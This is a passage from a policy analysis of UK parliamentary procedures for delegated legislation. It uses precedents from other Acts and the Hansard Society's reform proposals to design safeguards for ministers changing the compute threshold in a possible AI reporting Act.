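Negative regulations got longer debates because they were debated only if somebody objected, whereas affirmative regulations are debated whether or not anyone is interested. An AI Act that used the draft affirmative procedure would therefore guarantee MPs a debate on each new threshold, but the debate would probably be short.

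Under the negative procedure, by contrast, MPs may not get a debate in time to annul an instrument. In the same session, they tabled motions against 13 negative instruments. The Commons debated eight, five of them after the 40 days in which a vote could annul them. Even important regulations can go undebated. Fowler (2023), in *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system*, found that the Commons had not debated the order blocking Scotland's gender recognition bill.

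The last stage in the Lords can be very brief. On 9 December 2025 peers approved online safety regulations they had considered in Grand Committee five days earlier. The entry in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 9th December 2025* (2025) contains only the minister's motion and the words "Motion agreed."

### What rejection counts miss

A minister who expects to lose can withdraw the regulations before the vote. In July 2015 the government needed both Houses to approve an order relaxing the ban on hunting with dogs. The Scottish National Party announced that its 56 MPs would vote against the order, and the government, which had a majority of 12, cancelled the vote. The need for a vote stopped the order, but no list of rejected regulations includes it.

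Ministers sometimes retreat under the negative procedure too. In February 2013 they made regulations on when NHS bodies in England had to open services to competition. Doctors, peers and some of the government's own Liberal Democrat MPs objected that the rules went further than ministers had promised. The government replaced the regulations within about a month.

Both cases involved causes with millions of supporters. Few people would write to their MP about a compute threshold, so a minister would have less to fear from either procedure.

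England's count includes seven instruments that ministers withdrew, six of which they laid again. That is 1.5% of the total, about 150 times the historical rate of rejection. But ministers often withdraw an instrument only to correct a mistake, and the count does not include their reasons.

The evidence on drafting is much better. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments' *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* covers 1,324 instruments that the committee examined in the 2024–26 session. It reported 138 of them to the two Houses. It found defective drafting in 49 cases and doubted that the minister had the legal power in 21.

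Only one of the 138 instruments the committee reported was a draft affirmative instrument. If such drafts made up a fifth of the instruments it examined and had as many faults as the rest, it would have reported about 28. The committee attributes the difference to an arrangement under which departments routinely show these drafts to its lawyers before laying them, so that officials can correct mistakes before the regulations become law. These checks would be valuable for AI counting rules, because a badly worded rule on abandoned training runs could make a developer's honest report an offence.

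Parliamentary scrutiny therefore improves the drafting of regulations more reliably than it changes their policy. MPs who care where the threshold for reporting or registration is set would be unwise to rely on a later vote on the regulations.

### The Hansard Society's proposals

The Hansard Society, a charity that researches Parliament, began a review of the whole system of delegated legislation in 2021. Its *Delegated Legislation Review* describes the risk of rejection as "negligible" and finds no sensible link between what regulations do and the procedure they go through. The Act that grants the power fixes the procedure, perhaps decades before a minister writes the regulations.

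The Hansard Society's *Proposals for a New System for Delegated Legislation* (2023) proposes a new Act that would replace the existing procedures with a single one and let members of the two Houses decide how closely to examine each instrument when it reached Parliament.

Suppose a minister wanted to lower the AI threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The minister would lay a draft, and a new office of parliamentary staff would brief members on it. If the minister left out important information, such as an estimate of how many developers the change would affect, a joint committee of MPs and peers could delay approval. The same committee would also sort instruments, letting ministers sign uncontroversial ones immediately and sending more serious ones to a permanent Commons committee.

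That committee could question officials and outside experts as well as the minister. It would then debate a motion that its members could amend. They could approve the regulations on condition that the minister changed the figure to 3 × 10²⁵, but they could not rewrite the regulations themselves. Peers could ask the Commons to think again before approving an instrument. After the minister had signed, any member who had missed these stages would normally have 30 sitting days to propose revocation.

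Ministers could still make urgent regulations before Parliament saw them, but would have to make statements to both Houses, and the regulations would expire automatically. The remaining proposals include an agreement between Parliament and the government on what belongs in an Act, conditions for regulations on devolved matters, regular reports on how well each department prepares its instruments, and publication of drafts on Parliament's website.

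Conditional approval is the most useful proposal for a compute threshold because most disputes would be about the number. A government with a Commons majority could vote down every condition, as it can with amendments to a bill, but the minister would have to respond to the argument for 3 × 10²⁵ in front of MPs who had studied it.

Neither House has adopted the plan. The Hansard Society's *Evidence to the House of Commons Modernisation Committee* (2025) asked the committee, which reviews how the Commons works, to make delegated legislation a priority. In mid-2026 the committee was working on the appointment of acting committee chairs and on petition debates. The Commons Procedure Committee had seven inquiries open in April 2026, and Beyond the Vote, a site that tracks Parliament, lists none on delegated legislation.

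A private member's bill from the Liberal Democrat Lord Thomas of Gresford provided for "the conditional amendment of statutory instruments". It passed the Lords in June 2025, although a peer objected in the final debate that it arguably gave the Lords more power than the elected House (reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill*, 2025). The bill reached the Commons on 16 July and went no further before the session ended the following spring.

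The only change under way is a 60-minute limit on debates in the Lords, proposed in April 2026. It would not affect the typical debate there if the median length is still about 46 minutes.

### Safeguards that an AI Act could contain

Parliament is unlikely to reform the scrutiny system before it considers an AI bill, so any extra safeguards would have to be in the bill itself. Other Acts already use most of the proposed safeguards, with mixed results.

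A purpose clause limits what a minister can use a power for, and a court can enforce it. Its value depends on how narrow the purpose is. The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 lists the purposes for which ministers can impose sanctions, but one is to further "a foreign policy objective" of the government, which excludes very little. An AI Act could limit the power to finding out about models that might seriously endanger national security or public safety. A minister could not then use it to collect commercial information for an industrial strategy.

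A precise legal limit on a power can restrain ministers without a court case. The Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023 let ministers replace laws inherited from the EU, but only if the changes in a given area did not increase the overall regulatory burden. They used the power about 29 times. Eccles and Chen suggest in *The quiet expiry of Brexit's delegated powers* that the evidence needed to meet this test may have limited its use, along with a change of government and a shortage of civil servants.

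Parliament could set the first threshold in the Act and state what could justify changing it. The Climate Change Act 2008 did this for its 2050 target, an 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels. Ministers could change the percentage only after significant developments in climate science or in international law or policy, and only after taking advice from the independent Climate Change Committee. They raised it to 100% in June 2019. The Commons approved the draft order without a vote, and the new target became law 15 days after ministers laid the draft. The conditions ensured that ministers had expert advice, but Parliament did little to contest the change.

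A duty to consult AISI is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because ministers would be consulting their own officials. For ministers to get independent advice, the Act would have to make AISI independent or name an outside body. Even then, ministers could reject the advice. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 requires ministers to consult an expert advisory council before banning a substance, but they banned nitrous oxide against the council's advice.

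The Climate Change Act 2008 requires ministers to publish their reasons if they set a carbon budget, a five-year limit on emissions, at a different level from the one the Climate Change Committee recommends. This makes any disagreement visible. For the sixth carbon budget, in 2021, ministers adopted the recommended figure. Rishi Sunak later complained, as Prime Minister, that the Commons had debated it for only 17 minutes, and Fox (2023) used his complaint in *Letter to the Prime Minister* to argue for the Hansard Society's reforms. But the committee had published hundreds of pages of analysis six months before the vote, so anyone who doubted the figure could examine it. Publishing similar analysis for a compute threshold would probably do more good than a longer debate.

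The Act should require ministers to publish exemptions as well. In September 2026 the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Twelfth Report* examined a power that lets the Home Secretary change how the immigration rules apply without informing Parliament. A minister who could privately excuse an AI developer from reporting would have a similar power.

**Using different procedures to widen a duty and to update it** would direct Parliament's attention to the changes that matter most. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the longer procedure described earlier when ministers want to give another public body access to people's communications records. Procedure Browser's *Delegated Legislation Committee (DLC) debate (House of Commons) Business items* shows that MPs debated regulations under the Act in June 2025. Ministers rarely have to use procedures of this kind, so there is little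 evidence of how much the extra time achieves.

The 2023 Act on EU law uses the negative procedure when ministers update a rule to reflect new technology. The minimum wage is a closer model for a compute threshold, which would probably need revising as often. The adult rate has risen every year since 2000, under governments of different parties. The Low Pay Commission, made up of employers, trade unionists and independent experts, recommends new rates. Ministers who depart from its recommendations must give Parliament their reasons, and both Houses vote on the regulations.

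Expiry dates work only if ministers cannot easily extend them. The 2023 Act's power to replace EU laws ended on 23 June 2026, and many changes now need a new Act. But ministers could use regulations to extend the time limit on a power in the Energy Prices Act 2022. *Valerie Chairs Second Delegated Legislation Committee* (Vaz, 2026) describes the committee Vaz chaired in April 2026 to consider a further six-month extension.

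The powers in a 2011 Act to restrict terrorism suspects lapse every five years unless both Houses approve an order continuing them. Parliament approved such orders in 2016 and 2021, and the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026) lists a draft order to continue the powers again. This makes ministers return to Parliament, but MPs cannot amend the powers when they renew them.

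A standing expert committee can examine regulations in detail, which MPs rarely have time to do. Ministers must normally send draft benefit regulations to the Social Security Advisory Committee, then give Parliament its report and explain any advice they have rejected. In 2018 the committee examined plans to move existing claimants onto universal credit. Ministers extended claimants' minimum notice from one month to three. In January 2019, after further criticism from MPs, they dropped their request for power to move about three million people and asked instead to test the process on 10,000.

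The committee's weakness is that ministers can make urgent regulations without consulting it first, as they did in 2017 to tighten the rules for a disability benefit. Peers criticised the regulations but let them stand. The High Court quashed them that December, partly because they discriminated against people with mental health conditions. An AI Act should therefore make urgent regulations expire quickly, so that the experts examine them before ministers can make them permanent.

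### An illustrative design

One possible Act would combine most of these safeguards. It would require developers who operate in Britain or supply AI services there to report each training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, with later training counted towards that threshold, 30 days before the run starts. The Act would state the duty's purpose, list the information required, keep that information confidential and set the maximum penalty. Developers would not have to wait for a reply before starting the run.

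An independent technical committee, whose members served fixed terms, would publish a recommended threshold every January. It would use AISI's evidence and estimate how many developers the figure would cover. The minister would then have 28 days to lay regulations or explain why the old figure should stay. Each kind of change would have its own procedure:

| Change | Procedure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
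| The recommended threshold, if it covers no more than 50 developers | Negative, with 21 days' notice | It needs frequent revision, and the reasons are already public |
| Any other threshold that covers no more than 50 developers | Draft affirmative, with published reasons | The minister is departing from expert advice, perhaps to weaken the duty |
| An urgent cut in the threshold | Made affirmative, lasting at most 12 months | Waiting could be dangerous |
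| Rules for counting compute | Draft affirmative | Parliament's lawyers can correct errors before they cause offences |
| The layout of the form | Negative | It creates no new burden |
| Covering more than 50 developers, asking for new kinds of information or replacing compute as the trigger | Super-affirmative | These changes widen the duty, and MPs can ask for a different version |
| Higher penalties, licensing or a demand for the model itself | A new Act | Parliament would be creating a different law |

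If a change fell into two rows, the slower procedure would apply. This would stop a minister from bringing hundreds of developers into scope by adjusting the counting rules.

The limit of 50 developers is arbitrary, but it should last longer than a minimum threshold in FLOP. If the Act set the first threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and barred ministers from going below 10²⁴, they would reach that minimum in about 15 months at the sixfold annual rate. A limit on the number of developers also addresses MPs' main worry, that universities and start-ups will have to comply. If capable models spread to hundreds of companies, ministers would have to return to Parliament under the super-affirmative procedure and defend a much wider duty.

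The negative procedure needs one change because MPs seldom get a debate in time. The Act could adapt an Australian rule so that, if 50 MPs tabled a motion against a new threshold and the Commons did not vote on it within 40 days, the old threshold would return.

The minister's powers to change the duty would expire after five years, and only another Act could renew them. The duty itself would continue at the last threshold set, so opponents could not end it by delaying the renewal bill. But a fixed threshold would quickly go out of date, which would give ministers a reason to introduce that bill early.

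The design would depend heavily on the technical committee. Many of the people who understand training compute work for the companies or used to, and a minister could appoint members who were likely to recommend a high figure. Requiring a Commons select committee to approve the chair would help a little, but publishing the evidence behind each recommendation would help more, because outside researchers could check it.

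Suppose the design had already been in force, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, when Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models fell below it. The committee could recommend lowering it to 10²⁵ on 11 January 2027. If the minister used all 28 days, the regulations would arrive on 8 February and take effect on 1 March. By then, at the sixfold rate, the new threshold would be about 27% too high.
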